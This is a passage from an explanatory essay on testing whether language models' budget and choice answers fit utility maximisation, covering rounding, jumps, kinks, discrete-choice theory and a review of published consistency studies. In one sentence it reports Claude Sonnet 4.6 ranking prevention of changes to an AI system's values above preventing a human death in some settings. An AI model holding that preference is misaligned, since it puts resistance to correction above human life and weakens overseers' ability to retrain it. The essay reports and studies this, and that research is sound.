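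Recorded choices and choice probabilities give the same average, provided that the model samples in proportion to its probabilities. But recorded choices vary more, because each one is 0 or 1 even when the probability is 0.7 in every run. The variance of the Pampers measure, averaged over prices, was 0.1109 for choices and 0.0046 for probabilities, so using choices takes about 24 times as many runs for the same accuracy. The probabilities still vary because the text before the decisive word differs from run to run. With GPT-5.2, estimating price sensitivity from probabilities took about one-sixth as many runs.

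A 24-fold saving would cut the 625 answers in the office example to about 26. This saving is harder to achieve when the model allocates quantities, because a number such as 37.50 usually spans several tokens, the pieces of text a model writes one at a time. The experimenter could ask for whole numbers and calculate the average from the probability of each one. But if the model gives the number of coffees first, the probabilities for sandwiches still depend on the number of coffees it happened to choose.

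The method also saves little when a model reasons at length before answering. The reasoning may already have settled the allocation, in which case the final probabilities are close to 0 or 1 and add little information to the choice itself. For models that don't release their probabilities, repeated sampling is the only option.

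## What if the answers move in jumps?

The Slutsky test assumes that a small change in price produces a small change in the quantities chosen. Language models often round their answers, leave out some goods, or pick one option when they could have mixed several. When they do, their answers stay the same over a range of prices and change abruptly at the edge of that range.

### Round-number habits

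Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, asked four OpenAI models to act as financial advisers and divide the money of 1,000 invented clients among 20 investment products. Between 89 and 100 per cent of the percentages were multiples of five, although the prompt didn't ask for round numbers. Without rounding, about 20 per cent would be. When the models had to search the web first, the share fell to between 63 and 69 per cent for the three GPT-5.4 models, but only to 96 per cent for GPT-4o. The portfolios were about as concentrated as one split equally among five or six products. Since few holdings were below 5 per cent, several products must usually have received nothing, though the models were invited to select from the list.

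Models also favour round numbers when the answer isn't an amount of money. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100. Between 89 and 97 per cent of the ratings were multiples of five, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Awkward ranges such as 14 to 86 reduced the share of multiples of five to between 69 and 80 per cent. Raising the temperature had little effect, and GPT-5.2 still gave a multiple of five 88 per cent of the time at temperature 1.

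The habit depends on the question. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) finds that instruction-tuned models avoid round numbers when asked just to pick a number, but models without this tuning do not. An experimenter therefore needs to measure the habit in the budget questions themselves.

### What rounding does to the matrix

Suppose the buyer who spends 50, 30 and 20 per cent of its budget on folding, weather and translation rounds every answer to the nearest five hours. At the starting prices it buys 300, 120 and 60 hours. If the price of folding rises by one cent, with compensation, the exact answer for folding is about 299.25, which rounds back to 300. All seven questions get the same answer, so every entry in the estimated matrix is zero.

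A zero matrix is symmetric and negative semi-definite, so it meets both conditions even though neither has really been tested. The budget check does not help, because compensation always leaves the old bundle exactly affordable. A model that ignored the prices and repeated its first answer would get the same perfect result. The experimenter can expose the problem by raising the budget by a dollar and keeping prices fixed. A rounded order stays the same and leaves the dollar unspent. For the same reason, a demand function made only of flat steps cannot exhaust the budget at every combination of prices and budget, and the integrability theorem does not apply to it.

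Larger price steps make the answers move, but rounding then adds an error. If u is the rounding unit, each answer can be off by u/2. The central difference combines two answers, so the error in one entry is at most

(u/2 + u/2)/(2h) = u/(2h)

If the system rounds its answers to whole units, each estimated entry can be off by up to 0.5/h, where h is the price step in dollars. With a step of 10 cents, that is 5, or 25 if the system rounds to multiples of five. The gap between two mirrored entries can be off by twice as much.

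These errors are large enough to make a consistent buyer look inconsistent. Take the office buyer who always spends 37.5, 37.5 and 25 per cent on coffee, sandwiches and juice, starting from 100 dollars and prices of 1 dollar. Suppose the experimenter sets the compensation from the exact starting bundle, and the buyer rounds each later quantity separately:

| | Exact | Whole units | Multiples of five |
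|---|---|---|---|
| Juices when coffee costs 1.10, then 0.90 | 25.94, 24.06 | 26, 24 | 25, 25 |
| Coffees when juice costs 1.10, then 0.90 | 38.44, 36.56 | 38, 37 | 40, 35 |
| Effect of coffee price on juice, S_31 | 9.4 | 10 | 0 |
| Effect of juice price on coffee, S_13 | 9.4 | 5 | 25 |

Rounding to fives produces a false gap of 25, twice the true gap of 12.5 for the inconsistent assistant with c = 0.5. The budget check would detect this case, because the rounded order with juice at 1.10 costs 107.50 dollars and the budget is 102.50. A model that keeps to its budget has to spend whatever money is left on at least one good, often the last on the list. With three goods, the experimenter can then test symmetry on the other two alone.

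Rounding can also hide a real asymmetry. A model may choose round percentages of the budget and then convert them into exact quantities that spend the whole budget. If the assistant with c = 0.5 rounds the share it spends on juice to the nearest 5 per cent and divides the rest equally as before, the juice share is 25 per cent at equal prices and stays there for any single price change of less than 18 cents. Within that range the assistant behaves exactly like the fixed-share buyer, so it passes both conditions, and the numbers in its matrix look plausible. Price changes of 50 cents do move the share, and the estimated gap is then 14.1, reasonably close to the true value.

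### Choosing goods, units and steps

To detect an asymmetry of size g, the experimenter needs the largest possible rounding error in the gap, u/h, to be smaller than g. The step must therefore be larger than u/g. For a gap of 12.5 this gives:

| Rounding unit | Largest error in one entry at 10 cents | Largest error in the gap at 10 cents | Step at which the gap error equals 12.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
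| 1 | 5 | 10 | 8 cents |
| 5 | 25 | 50 | 40 cents |
| 10 | 50 | 100 | 80 cents |

These steps are minimums, and doubling them leaves a larger margin. Larger steps also increase the bias in the slopes, but for this assistant the bias is only about 0.6 even with 80-cent steps.

The other way to reduce the error is to make the quantities larger relative to the rounding unit. With ten times the budget at the same prices, this assistant's gap is 125 instead of 12.5, and whole-unit rounding matters a tenth as much. This doesn't help if the model then rounds to fifties instead of fives, and switching from hours to minutes carries the same risk. Asking for two decimals would reduce the error to 0.05 at a 10-cent step, provided the model uses them.

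A pilot batch shows whether the model rounds its answers. Ross and Lo measure rounding with an index that is 0 when a fifth of the whole-number answers are multiples of five and 1 when all of them are. The models they tested scored between 0.87 and 1 without web search. In a budget experiment, the pilot should use awkward amounts such as 1,187 dollars, because a budget of 1,200 at prices of 2, 3 and 4 gives round answers even for a buyer that never rounds. The pilot also shows which goods the model doesn't buy, and the experimenter should replace any that stay at zero after every price change.

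Randomness in the answers can reduce the error from rounding. If a model's quantities before rounding follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, rounding them to multiples of five has almost no effect on the average. With a standard deviation of 1, the average can still be off by about 0.7 units. When the answers hardly vary, the experimenter can create variation by repeating the batch from many slightly different starting prices and budgets, then averaging the slopes. This removes much of the rounding error, but the result describes a range of budgets instead of one.

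### Jumps that fit a utility function

Even a perfect maximiser's choices can jump. Suppose an office can order only whole coffees and sandwiches, and its utility is the number of coffees times the number of sandwiches. With 10 dollars, and prices of 2 dollars for a coffee and 3 for a sandwich, the best order is two of each, which gives a utility of 4. If coffee rises to 2.01 dollars, that order costs 10.02, and the best order the office can still afford is three coffees and one sandwich. The price rise therefore makes the office buy more coffee, and leaves 97 cents unspent. Its utility function has not changed, and with two cents of compensation it would have repeated its first order.

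GARP uses only prices and bundles, not derivatives, but it also needs a change when goods come in whole units. The standard test counts a buyer as strictly preferring its choice to any bundle that would have cost less. If the money saved could not have bought another unit of anything, though, the two bundles might be equally good. The experimenter should count a preference as strict only when the money saved would have bought at least one more unit.

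Perfect substitutes produce the largest jumps. A buyer that wants as many hot drinks as possible, whether coffee or tea, spends everything on the cheaper one. With 100 dollars, it buys 101 coffees when coffee costs 99 cents and tea 1.01 dollars, and 101 teas when the two prices swap. Gui and Toubia's simulated Coca-Cola buyers behaved like this. At equal prices the buyer has no single best bundle, and the estimated slope doesn't converge as the price step shrinks. If the buyer happens to split its money equally, the estimate of S_11 is about −530 with 10-cent steps and −1,030 with five-cent steps. An estimate that doubles when the step halves is a sign of a jump at the starting prices.

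These buyers differ from inconsistent ones in the direction of their jumps. WARP requires compensated purchases to move against prices on balance, however large the movement. A buyer who put all its money into the more expensive drink would jump just as far, but each time it would pass over the other order, which would have cost only 98 dollars. Those choices would violate WARP, although the CCEI would still be 0.98.

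Rounding can create a contradiction of this kind. Suppose an office wants one sandwich with every coffee, so the share it spends on coffee rises with coffee's price. If sandwiches cost 1 dollar and coffee rises from 90 to 91 cents, the exact coffee share rises from 47.4 to 47.6 per cent. Rounded to the nearest 5 per cent, it jumps from 45 to 50.

| Coffee price | Budget | Coffees | Sandwiches | Cost at first prices | Cost at second prices |
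|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100.00 | 50.00 | 55.00 | 100.00 | 100.50 |
| 0.91 | 100.50 | 55.22 | 50.25 | 99.95 | 100.50 |

The office could have repeated its first order in the second question. In the first question, the second order would have left five cents unspent. The two orders therefore violate GARP, and no utility function fits them if the goods are divisible and more is better. Five cents is so little that an experimenter might reasonably attribute the violation to rounding and still describe the underlying preferences as consistent.

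### Kinks and the integrability theorem

Between smooth demand and jumps lies demand that is continuous but has kinks. Kinks typically appear where a buyer starts or stops buying a good. In an example from Hosoya's work on non-smooth demand, a buyer's utility is √x_1 + x_2. When the goods cost 1 and 4 dollars, the first 4 dollars of any budget go on good 1 and every further dollar goes on good 2. Purchases change gradually as the budget passes 4 dollars, but the Slutsky matrix changes at once from all zeros to

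| | Price of good 1 | Price of good 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Good 1 | −8 | 2 |
| Good 2 | 2 | −0.5 |

Both matrices are symmetric and negative semi-definite. At a budget of exactly 4 dollars the matrix does not exist, and an experimenter who only raises prices can be misled there. With 10-cent steps, raising the price of good 1 gives an S_21 of 1.9, but raising the price of good 2 gives an S_12 of zero. Using both increases and decreases in each price gives 0.95 and 0.99, which are nearly symmetric and roughly halfway between the two matrices.

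Hosoya's theorem covers demand functions that are locally Lipschitz. Within any closed and bounded range of positive prices and budgets, the bundle changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in prices and budget. Such a function can have kinks but not jumps. By Rademacher's theorem, it has slopes almost everywhere, so the combinations of prices and budget without a Slutsky matrix take up no volume. If the function also always spends the whole budget, it comes from maximising a utility function if and only if its Slutsky matrix is symmetric and negative semi-definite almost everywhere.

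Recovering utility means following the compensated budget along a line of prices. A line also takes up no volume, so the matrix might be missing at every point on it. Hosoya's proof handles this by shifting the starting budget slightly. Most of the nearby paths only rarely meet points where the matrix is missing, and the argument carries over from them to the original path. For the buyer in the example, the method recovers a score that ranks bundles exactly as √x_1 + x_2 does.

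The office that rounds its coffee share shows why the theorem has to rule out jumps. The office spends its whole budget and satisfies homogeneity. Except at the prices where the share jumps, it behaves like a fixed-share buyer, so its Slutsky matrix is symmetric and negative semi-definite almost everywhere. Yet its two orders violate GARP. The inconsistency comes entirely from the jumps, where the matrix is undefined, so the test can't detect it.

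Preferences can't always be recovered from demand, even when it is continuous. In 1977, Andreu Mas-Colell found a continuous demand function that fits two different continuous rankings. One of Hosoya's equivalent conditions is that a unique concave solution exists for the compensated budget. He leaves open whether this condition still characterises utility maximisation when demand is continuous but Lipschitz only in the budget.

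### One option instead of a mixture

Many realistic questions don't allow a mixture of options. An assistant that must fund a single project, for example, will keep choosing the same one until a price changes enough to make it switch. The probability of each choice can still change smoothly. Suppose the highest price at which a model will buy a plan is spread evenly between 0 and 10 dollars across contexts. In each context the model either buys or doesn't, but the share of contexts in which it buys at price p is 1 − p/10, a straight line. *Linear Demand Systems are Consistent with Discrete Choice* (Rodrigues, 2026) extends this idea to many products and shows how varied consumers who each buy at most one item can generate linear total demand. Total demand has kinks where some group of consumers stops buying a product.

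The test can therefore use choice probabilities, estimated from repeated answers or read from the model's token probabilities. The standard theory is the additive random-utility model. Option i has a fixed value v_i plus a random term ε_i, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. Let G be the average total of the chosen option:

G(v) = average of max(v_1 + ε_1, v_2 + ε_2, v_3 + ε_3)

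Raise v_1 by a tiny amount. The maximum rises by that amount whenever the chooser takes option 1, and otherwise stays the same. So G rises at a rate equal to the probability of option 1:

∂G/∂v_i = P_i

*Discrete choice prox-functions on the simplex* (2019) gives this result under its usual name, the Williams–Daly–Zachary theorem. Differentiating again gives

∂P_i/∂v_j = ∂²G/∂v_i∂v_j = ∂P_j/∂v_i

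The effect of option j's value on the probability of i equals the effect of i's value on the probability of j. This follows from the argument used for the expenditure function, with G in its place. It also follows directly, because a small improvement in either option switches the choice between them only when they are almost tied for first place, and those cases are the same whichever option improves. G is convex because it averages the maximum of straight lines, so the counterpart of negative semi-definiteness is that probabilities move, on balance, in the same direction as values.

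In the logit model, the random terms are independent and follow a particular bell-like distribution. *Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2026) notes that G is then, up to a constant, the logarithm of the sum of the e^(v_i). Its slopes are

P_i = e^(v_i)/(e^(v_1) + e^(v_2) + e^(v_3))

and the cross-effects are ∂P_i/∂v_j = −P_i·P_j. Suppose an assistant funds folding, weather or translation with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

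| | Value of folding | Value of weather | Value of translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of folding | 0.25 | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| Probability of weather | −0.15 | 0.21 | −0.06 |
| Probability of translation | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0.16 |

Each row adds up to zero because raising all three values equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. If each dollar of price lowers an option's value by 0.1, a one-dollar rise in the price of weather adds about 1.5 percentage points to the probability of choosing folding, and a one-dollar rise in the price of folding adds the same amount to the probability of choosing weather.

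Fitting a logit with a common price coefficient to the answers and then checking its symmetry doesn't test the answers, because the formula guarantees a symmetric result whatever they were. Even a pass that the formula doesn't guarantee can't establish that the choices fit a random-utility model. *Fenchel-Young Estimators of Perturbed Utility Models* (2026) shows that the same slope relation holds for choosers who set their probabilities by weighing the options' values against a penalty, including cases that no random-utility model can reproduce.

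### When the budget matters

An experimenter changes prices and budgets, not values, and this makes symmetry a stricter condition for single choices than for divisible goods. Bhattacharya (2019), in *Income Effects and Rationalizability in Multinomial Choice Models*, considers a buyer with budget w who takes one option and keeps a_j = w − p_j, the money left after buying option j. Probabilities always add up to 1, so

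∂P_j/∂a_j + (sum over the other options k of ∂P_k/∂a_j) = 0

If symmetry holds, we can replace each ∂P_k/∂a_j in the equation with ∂P_j/∂a_k. The equation then implies that raising every leftover amount by a dollar, which is the same as adding a dollar to the budget, has no effect on P_j. Symmetry therefore holds only if the budget does not affect the choice. Bhattacharya proves that the two properties are equivalent in this setting.

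A consistent buyer can therefore fail the symmetry test. Suppose a buyer with 100 dollars chooses between option A at 40 dollars, option B at 20 dollars and buying nothing, and values leftover money by its logarithm. An extra dollar adds about 1/60 to its utility after buying A, which leaves 60 dollars, and about 1/80 after buying B, which leaves 80. A's price therefore affects the probability of choosing B 1.33 times (80/60) as strongly as B's price affects the probability of choosing A.

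Bhattacharya replaces symmetry with the condition that this ratio must equal a function of the money left after buying A divided by a function of the money left after buying B. Changing the price of a third option must therefore leave the ratio unchanged. Together with conditions on how the probabilities rise and fall, this condition on the ratio is necessary and sufficient for an additive random-utility model. An experimenter can also make the complication negligible by giving the buyer a large budget. With 10,000 dollars, the ratio in the example is 9,980/9,960, or about 1.002, so ordinary symmetry is a good approximation.

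With only one item to buy or refuse, no separate symmetry condition remains. Bhattacharya's *The Empirical Content of Binary Choice Models* (2019) shows that, under mild technical conditions, a smooth purchase probability q(p, w) fits some population of utility maximisers if and only if

∂q/∂p ≤ 0 and ∂q/∂p + ∂q/∂w ≤ 0

The second inequality applies when the price and the budget both rise by a dollar. Buying then leaves as much money as before, while refusing leaves a dollar more, so buying cannot become more likely.

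For yes-or-no choices, the test adds the price response and the budget response directly, whereas the ordinary Slutsky formula first multiplies the budget response by the quantity bought. Suppose the share of yes answers, q, is 0.5, falls by 0.02 per dollar of price and rises by 0.03 per dollar of budget. The ordinary formula gives −0.02 + 0.5 × 0.03 = −0.005, which appears to pass. The correct sum is −0.02 + 0.03 = 0.01, which fails. An experimenter who puts average yes-or-no answers into the ordinary matrix can therefore miss a violation.

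Probabilities can also change unevenly as the numbers in a question change. *CBEval* (2024) varied the percentage loss in a choice between stocks and recorded GPT-4o-mini's probability of preferring stock A. That probability should have fallen steadily as the loss grew, but it peaked at multiples of 10. In a price experiment, a round starting price between two unround ones could have the same effect, so prices of $1.97, $2.07 and $2.17 are safer than $1.90, $2.00 and $2.10.

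## What have tests of language models found?

No published study appears to have estimated a Slutsky matrix from an AI system's choices. Researchers have run many other consistency tests on language models, but each lacks something needed to estimate the matrix. Some offer only two goods, some never change a price, and others ask the model to pick one option instead of dividing a budget. Their results are the closest evidence available, but most are relevant to only one of the two conditions, if any.

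### Two goods

In 2023, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to divide 100 points between two goods in 25 questions with random exchange rates. They used four pairs of goods: two risky assets, a payment today and one in a month, money for the decision maker and for a stranger, and meat and tomatoes. They ran each set of 25 questions 100 times, and 347 Americans did the same kind of task.

Depending on the goods, between 81 and 95 of the 100 runs satisfied GARP. The questions were demanding enough for this to mean something, since 99.9 per cent of simulated buyers who split their points at random violated it. The average CCEI was higher for GPT-3.5 than for people in all four domains, but it fell sharply when the questions took a different form:

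| Goods | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, exchange rate reversed | GPT-3.5, list of 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Payments now and later | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for self and stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

The standard version gave exchange rates as units per point, and the reversed version as points per unit. People also became less consistent in the two alternative versions, but by less than GPT-3.5 did. Raising the temperature or giving the model a different age, sex or education made no significant difference.

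The preferences that Chen and colleagues fitted to the standard answers suggest how GPT-3.5 may have been so consistent. They imply that the model weighted the two goods almost equally and held them in the ratio

x_A/x_B = (p_B/p_A)^k

where k works out at 1.95, 1.87, 2.08 and 1.96 in the four domains. A very simple rule gives a k of exactly 2, which is to divide the points in proportion to the two exchange rates in the question. If a point buys three units of meat or one of tomatoes, the rule puts 75 points on meat and 25 on tomatoes, whatever the buyer thinks of either food. These choices fit the utility function √x_A + √x_B, so they pass every test.

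When the exchange rate is reversed, a model that divides its points in proportion to the stated numbers buys equal quantities of both goods at any prices. GPT-3.5's response to prices nearly vanished for risky assets and for payments over time, which fits this rule. But buying equal quantities would satisfy GARP, so the lower scores show that the model did not follow the rule throughout. Chen and colleagues suggest that it relied on common phrases such as "50-50 split" when the wording was unfamiliar.

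This experiment had only two goods, so it tests only negative semi-definiteness. In the standard version, GPT-3.5 came very close to satisfying it at the prices tested. In the reversed version, it tended to give the stranger and itself more of whatever had become relatively expensive, and its choices contradicted each other badly (CCEI of 0.698). *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) repeats the tasks on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller models, again with two goods.

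Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, used a similar task to test whether an assigned role makes a model less consistent. Wen instructed o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, to act as a biotechnology expert, an economist or a basic agent with no speciality. The average CCEI was 0.916 for the basic agent, 0.298 for the economist and 0.127 for the biotechnology expert. Wen concludes that specialisation reduces economic rationality.

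The paper's other results give this conclusion little support. The biotechnology expert had the worst score but the fewest GARP violations of the three agents, with 88 compared with 99 for the basic agent and 100 for the economist. Another basic agent had 70 violations and a CCEI of 0.85, so the two basic agents differed by more violations than the first did from either specialist. Wen also gives GPT-3.5's score in the 2023 experiment as 0.873, although Chen and colleagues report at least 0.997 in every domain for the standard version.

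The lowest scores are strange. A CCEI of 0.127 requires a loop in which every bundle the agent passed over would have cost less than 13 per cent of its budget. An agent that spends its whole budget can produce such a loop only by spending most of its money on goods that cost about eight times as much as in another question. A role might cause this, but so might a mistake in processing the answers, such as swapping the two goods. If the scores are right, they show a severe failure of negative semi-definiteness, but they can't show anything about symmetry.

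### More than two goods

High scores with two goods may not carry over to harder tasks. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) uses data from an experiment in which 154 people each divided 50 budgets among three assets. Only 20 satisfied GARP, and the average CCEI was 0.870, well below the averages for people in the two-good tasks. Part of the gap may come from the larger number of budgets, which gives each person more chances to contradict themselves.

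The AI system in *GARP-EFM* is closer in form to a demand function than any language model in these tests. It is a version of Chronos-2, Amazon's forecasting model, which takes a person's past purchases and a list of future prices and predicts the quantities the person will buy. Aguiar and Kashaev trained it further on artificial purchase histories that satisfy GARP. This cut the error in predicting the next purchase by 31 per cent, and the error over the next five to 15 purchases by 17 to 18 per cent. A Slutsky matrix would be easy to compute from the forecasts, because anyone can change the prices and read off the new quantities. That matrix would describe the person whose purchases the system predicts, not any preferences of the system's own.

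Seror's experiment on moral questions has five dimensions, so a model's choices can contradict each other in loops that comparing them two at a time would not reveal. For each of the 39 models, he generated 1,000 sets of random answers from the same lists of options the model had seen. A model passed at the 5 per cent level if no more than 5 per cent of its random sets had a CCEI at least as high as the model's.

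| Level | Models that passed | Passes expected if all 39 answered at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 0.4 |
| 5% | 7 | 2 |
| 10% | 9 | 4 |

If the models were independent and all answered at random, seven or more would pass at the 5 per cent level only about three times in a thousand. So at least some of the seven were probably not choosing at random, though one or two may have passed by luck. The seven included GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and a Llama model with only about a billion parameters, so a model did not need to be large to pass.

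A model can pass this test and still make choices that are far from fitting a utility function. None of the seven that passed satisfied GARP, and the lowest CCEI among them was 0.333. Failing is also weak evidence of inconsistency. Each budget allowed 521 combinations of whole-number answers, but the model saw only a random 100 of them, so any one favourite combination would have been missing from about four lists in five. As Seror points out, a model with stable preferences could then violate GARP because its preferred combination was not on the list.

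Seror also fitted a utility function to each of the seven. Their ideal answers were between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the middle of the 0-to-5 scale. The small Llama model had answered 0 to all five statements when it was free to choose, yet its fitted ideals lay between 2.2 and 2.8. He suggests that the unrestricted answers may reflect self-censorship. Random choices could also explain the fitted ideals, because choices made at random from lists that treat both ends of the scale alike would average out near the middle.

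Since GARP covers loops of every length, Seror's test bears on both Slutsky conditions together. Its scores don't separate contradictions between two answers from longer loops, so a low score can't show whether a model failed negative semi-definiteness or only symmetry.

*Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) covers more goods than any of these experiments. Four commercial models divided the social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas of spending. All four gave far less to pensions, and more to housing and employment, than the real budgets do. Twelve goods would allow a test of 55 independent symmetry restrictions, but the models divided only one existing budget for each country, so their answers show their priorities but not how they respond to prices. An experimenter could turn this into a Slutsky test by using matching grants to vary the prices.

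### Choosing between listed outcomes

The most influential evidence for utility functions in language models comes from choices without budgets. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 written outcomes. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ, and the probability of choosing A over B is

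Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If A's average is one unit higher than B's and both spreads are 1, the model should choose A about 76 per cent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues found that this formula fits larger models' choices better, and that different companies' models have similar utilities. They concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow. The formula still fit when they translated the questions into seven languages, reworded them or added unrelated text before them. They also checked whether the choices were transitive and whether the models treated lotteries consistently with their outcomes.

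Under the formula, a model chooses A over B more than half the time exactly when A has the higher average. Majority choices therefore cannot form loops such as A over B, B over C and C over A, so a good fit is evidence against such loops. For budget choices, ruling out loops of three or more is what symmetry adds to WARP, so this is the closest these studies come to testing symmetry. No outcome has a price, so the studies don't measure a slope.

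Other tests also find few loops. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, had ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models choose between gambles that psychologists had designed to tempt people into intransitive choices. They collected 60,000 answers, with the gambles in both orders and six different formats. One of their tests asks whether a model could be drawing its answer each time from a mixture of consistent rankings. With P_AB as the probability of choosing A over B, the main requirement is

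P_AB + P_BC − P_AC ≤ 1

for any three gambles. They found substantial evidence of a violation in only 11 cases, all of them in models tuned for chat.

Untuned models may have passed because they ignored the gambles, so these results don't show that tuning makes models less rational. A model that always picks whichever gamble comes first chooses each one half the time once the two orders are combined. Every probability is then 0.5, so the left-hand side is 0.5 and the model passes without having any preferences among the gambles. Only a model that responds to the gambles can violate the condition, and tuned models probably respond to them more.

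*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports somewhat more informative results from tests with portfolios. The models' choices rarely formed cycles, favored portfolios with higher returns and less risk, and changed smoothly as the experimenters gradually changed the portfolios. A Slutsky matrix is defined only if choices change smoothly. The models were less reliable at ignoring economically irrelevant features, such as labels. Their attitudes to risk also differed enough that they ranked the same portfolios differently.

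In the newest of these tests, *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (2026) had GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash choose from menus of Apple Watches. The 8,807 menus were drawn from 18 watches and included every pair, every group of three and a sample of the larger sets. The paper tested whether the choice probabilities fit a random-utility model, which requires that adding a watch to a menu never raises the probability of choosing one already there.

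DeepSeek V4 Flash's choices came closer to fitting a utility function than GPT-6 Luna's, but this comparison alone doesn't show that either model's choices fit one well. The experiment varied which watches were available but not their prices, so it measured none of the price responses that Slutsky symmetry compares.

### Making one option better

Ajayi and colleagues argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of outcomes is too easy, and that real values should extend to new cases. For example, a model that chooses A over B should also choose an improved A over B. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven versions of each, calling each set a ladder. A ladder might run from a deep recession to a mild one, with the original outcome in the middle.

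After checks by people and by GPT-5.5, 100 ladders of seven steps remained. Each model compared every step with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per statement, with the options in reverse order half the time. This gives 3,000 curves per model, one for each pairing of a ladder with a statement. A curve shows how often the model chose each step of the ladder over the statement, and it passes if it never falls from one step to the next.

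On average, only about 60 per cent of curves passed. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they agreed with the intended order about 97 per cent of the time, so they could recognise which step was better. A failure can therefore mean that a model prefers A to B and an improved A to A, but also prefers B to the improved A.

Six models took the test both with and without time to reason. The table gives the percentage of curves that passed, and the percentage with a statistically clear trend across the seven steps:

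| Model | Passed, no reasoning | Passed, reasoning | Clear trend, no reasoning | Clear trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 | 86.1 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 | 77.2 | 66.3 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 | 89.6 | 74.3 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 | 79.1 | 75.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 63.5 | 58.0 |

Ajayi and colleagues argue against the idea that coherence comes with scale. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4, and Nano with reasoning did better than GPT-5.4 without it. They suggest that training small models on the outputs of larger ones may make them more coherent. Because of these results, Andrews calls the strength of the original finding contested. He also cites a 2026 study by Tak and colleagues in which reasoning models kept more closely to the axioms of expected utility. This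 agrees with the table except for GLM-4.5, which passed less often when it reasoned.

A weakness in the pass rate affects all these comparisons. A model passes if it chooses the same side at every step, however much the ladder improves, because a curve that stays at zero or 100 per cent never falls. Those choices can be coherent, for example when the other statement describes a catastrophe, but a pass then doesn't show whether the model responds to the improvement. With reasoning, 80.1 per cent of Opus 4.6's curves passed but only 58.0 per cent had a clear trend, so at least 22 per cent passed without one. A buyer whose rounded answers give a zero Slutsky matrix passes in the same way.

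Reasoning made clear trends less common in all six models, including the five whose pass rate rose. Some of that rise probably comes from answers becoming more decisive rather than more coherent. For GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning, the pass rate understates coherence, because a small dip counts the same as a complete reversal. Most of its curves had a clear trend, yet three-quarters contained a dip somewhere.

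Chance could also produce dips. If a consistent model's true rates rose by five percentage points at each step, from 35 to 65 per cent, then with 20 comparisons per step the measured rate would fall between any given pair of neighbouring steps about a third of the time, and the whole curve would pass well under one time in ten. Chance explains less here because Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to zero and most of the models' answers were close to unanimous. Still, anyone repeating the test should compare the pass rate with that of a simulated consistent model with the same amount of noise.

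The results by subject are even less certain. With reasoning, the models passed on 89 per cent of curves about life and species, but only 39 per cent of those about personal freedom and 43 per cent of those about religion. Ajayi and colleagues think the models may be reproducing disagreements in their training data. But of the 100 ladders, only four concern life and species, three personal freedom and one religion, so a few awkwardly written steps could account for the difference.

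A model that becomes less likely to choose an option after that option improves violates the single-choice counterpart of negative semi-definiteness, so failures on the ladders count against that condition. The ladders don't test symmetry, because testing it would require questions with at least three options.

### Changing the task around the question

A model's choices can also be consistent within each setting but differ between settings. Trhlik and colleagues asked five models to choose between pairs of outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no surrounding task. The question stayed the same. They then fitted a separate set of utilities for each setting.

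The order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed between settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but on average across the models, 60.8 per cent of outcomes moved significantly between at least two settings. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI system's values above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other settings.

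The rates at which models traded one outcome for another changed more. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest. For trades between human life and a million dollars, the ratio was 1.84. Some of this variation is measurement error, because the largest of five noisy estimates would exceed the smallest even if the true rate never changed. The most extreme ratios may be especially unreliable, because dividing by a utility close to zero can turn a small error into a very large one.

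A separate experiment with rankings of countries suggests that noise does not explain everything. In Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task significantly altered the choices in 22 of 60 comparisons. Rewording the question did so in 3 of 30, and changing the temperature in 8 of 150. Trhlik and colleagues also found that prompts with no task often gave unusual rankings, so they are not a neutral baseline. Mazeika and colleagues had checked their utilities against rewording and irrelevant text, but those checks do not cover a change of task.

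Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the models' preferences change or only their guesses about what the user wants. A model writing a Reddit post may be predicting what a Reddit user would say. Neither explanation bears directly on symmetry or negative semi-definiteness, because a model could satisfy both conditions within every setting and have a different utility function in each.

A shift of this size would ruin a Slutsky estimate that combined choices made under different settings. Suppose a model divides 100 dollars equally between two causes that each cost 1 dollar a unit, and a new setting doubles the weight it gives to the first relative to the second. It then buys about 67 units of the first cause instead of 50. If the experimenter raises that cause's price by 10 cents in one setting and lowers it by 10 cents in the other, the change of setting alone shifts the estimated response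 by about 83 units per dollar, compared with a true response of 25.

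## What does passing show about an AI system?

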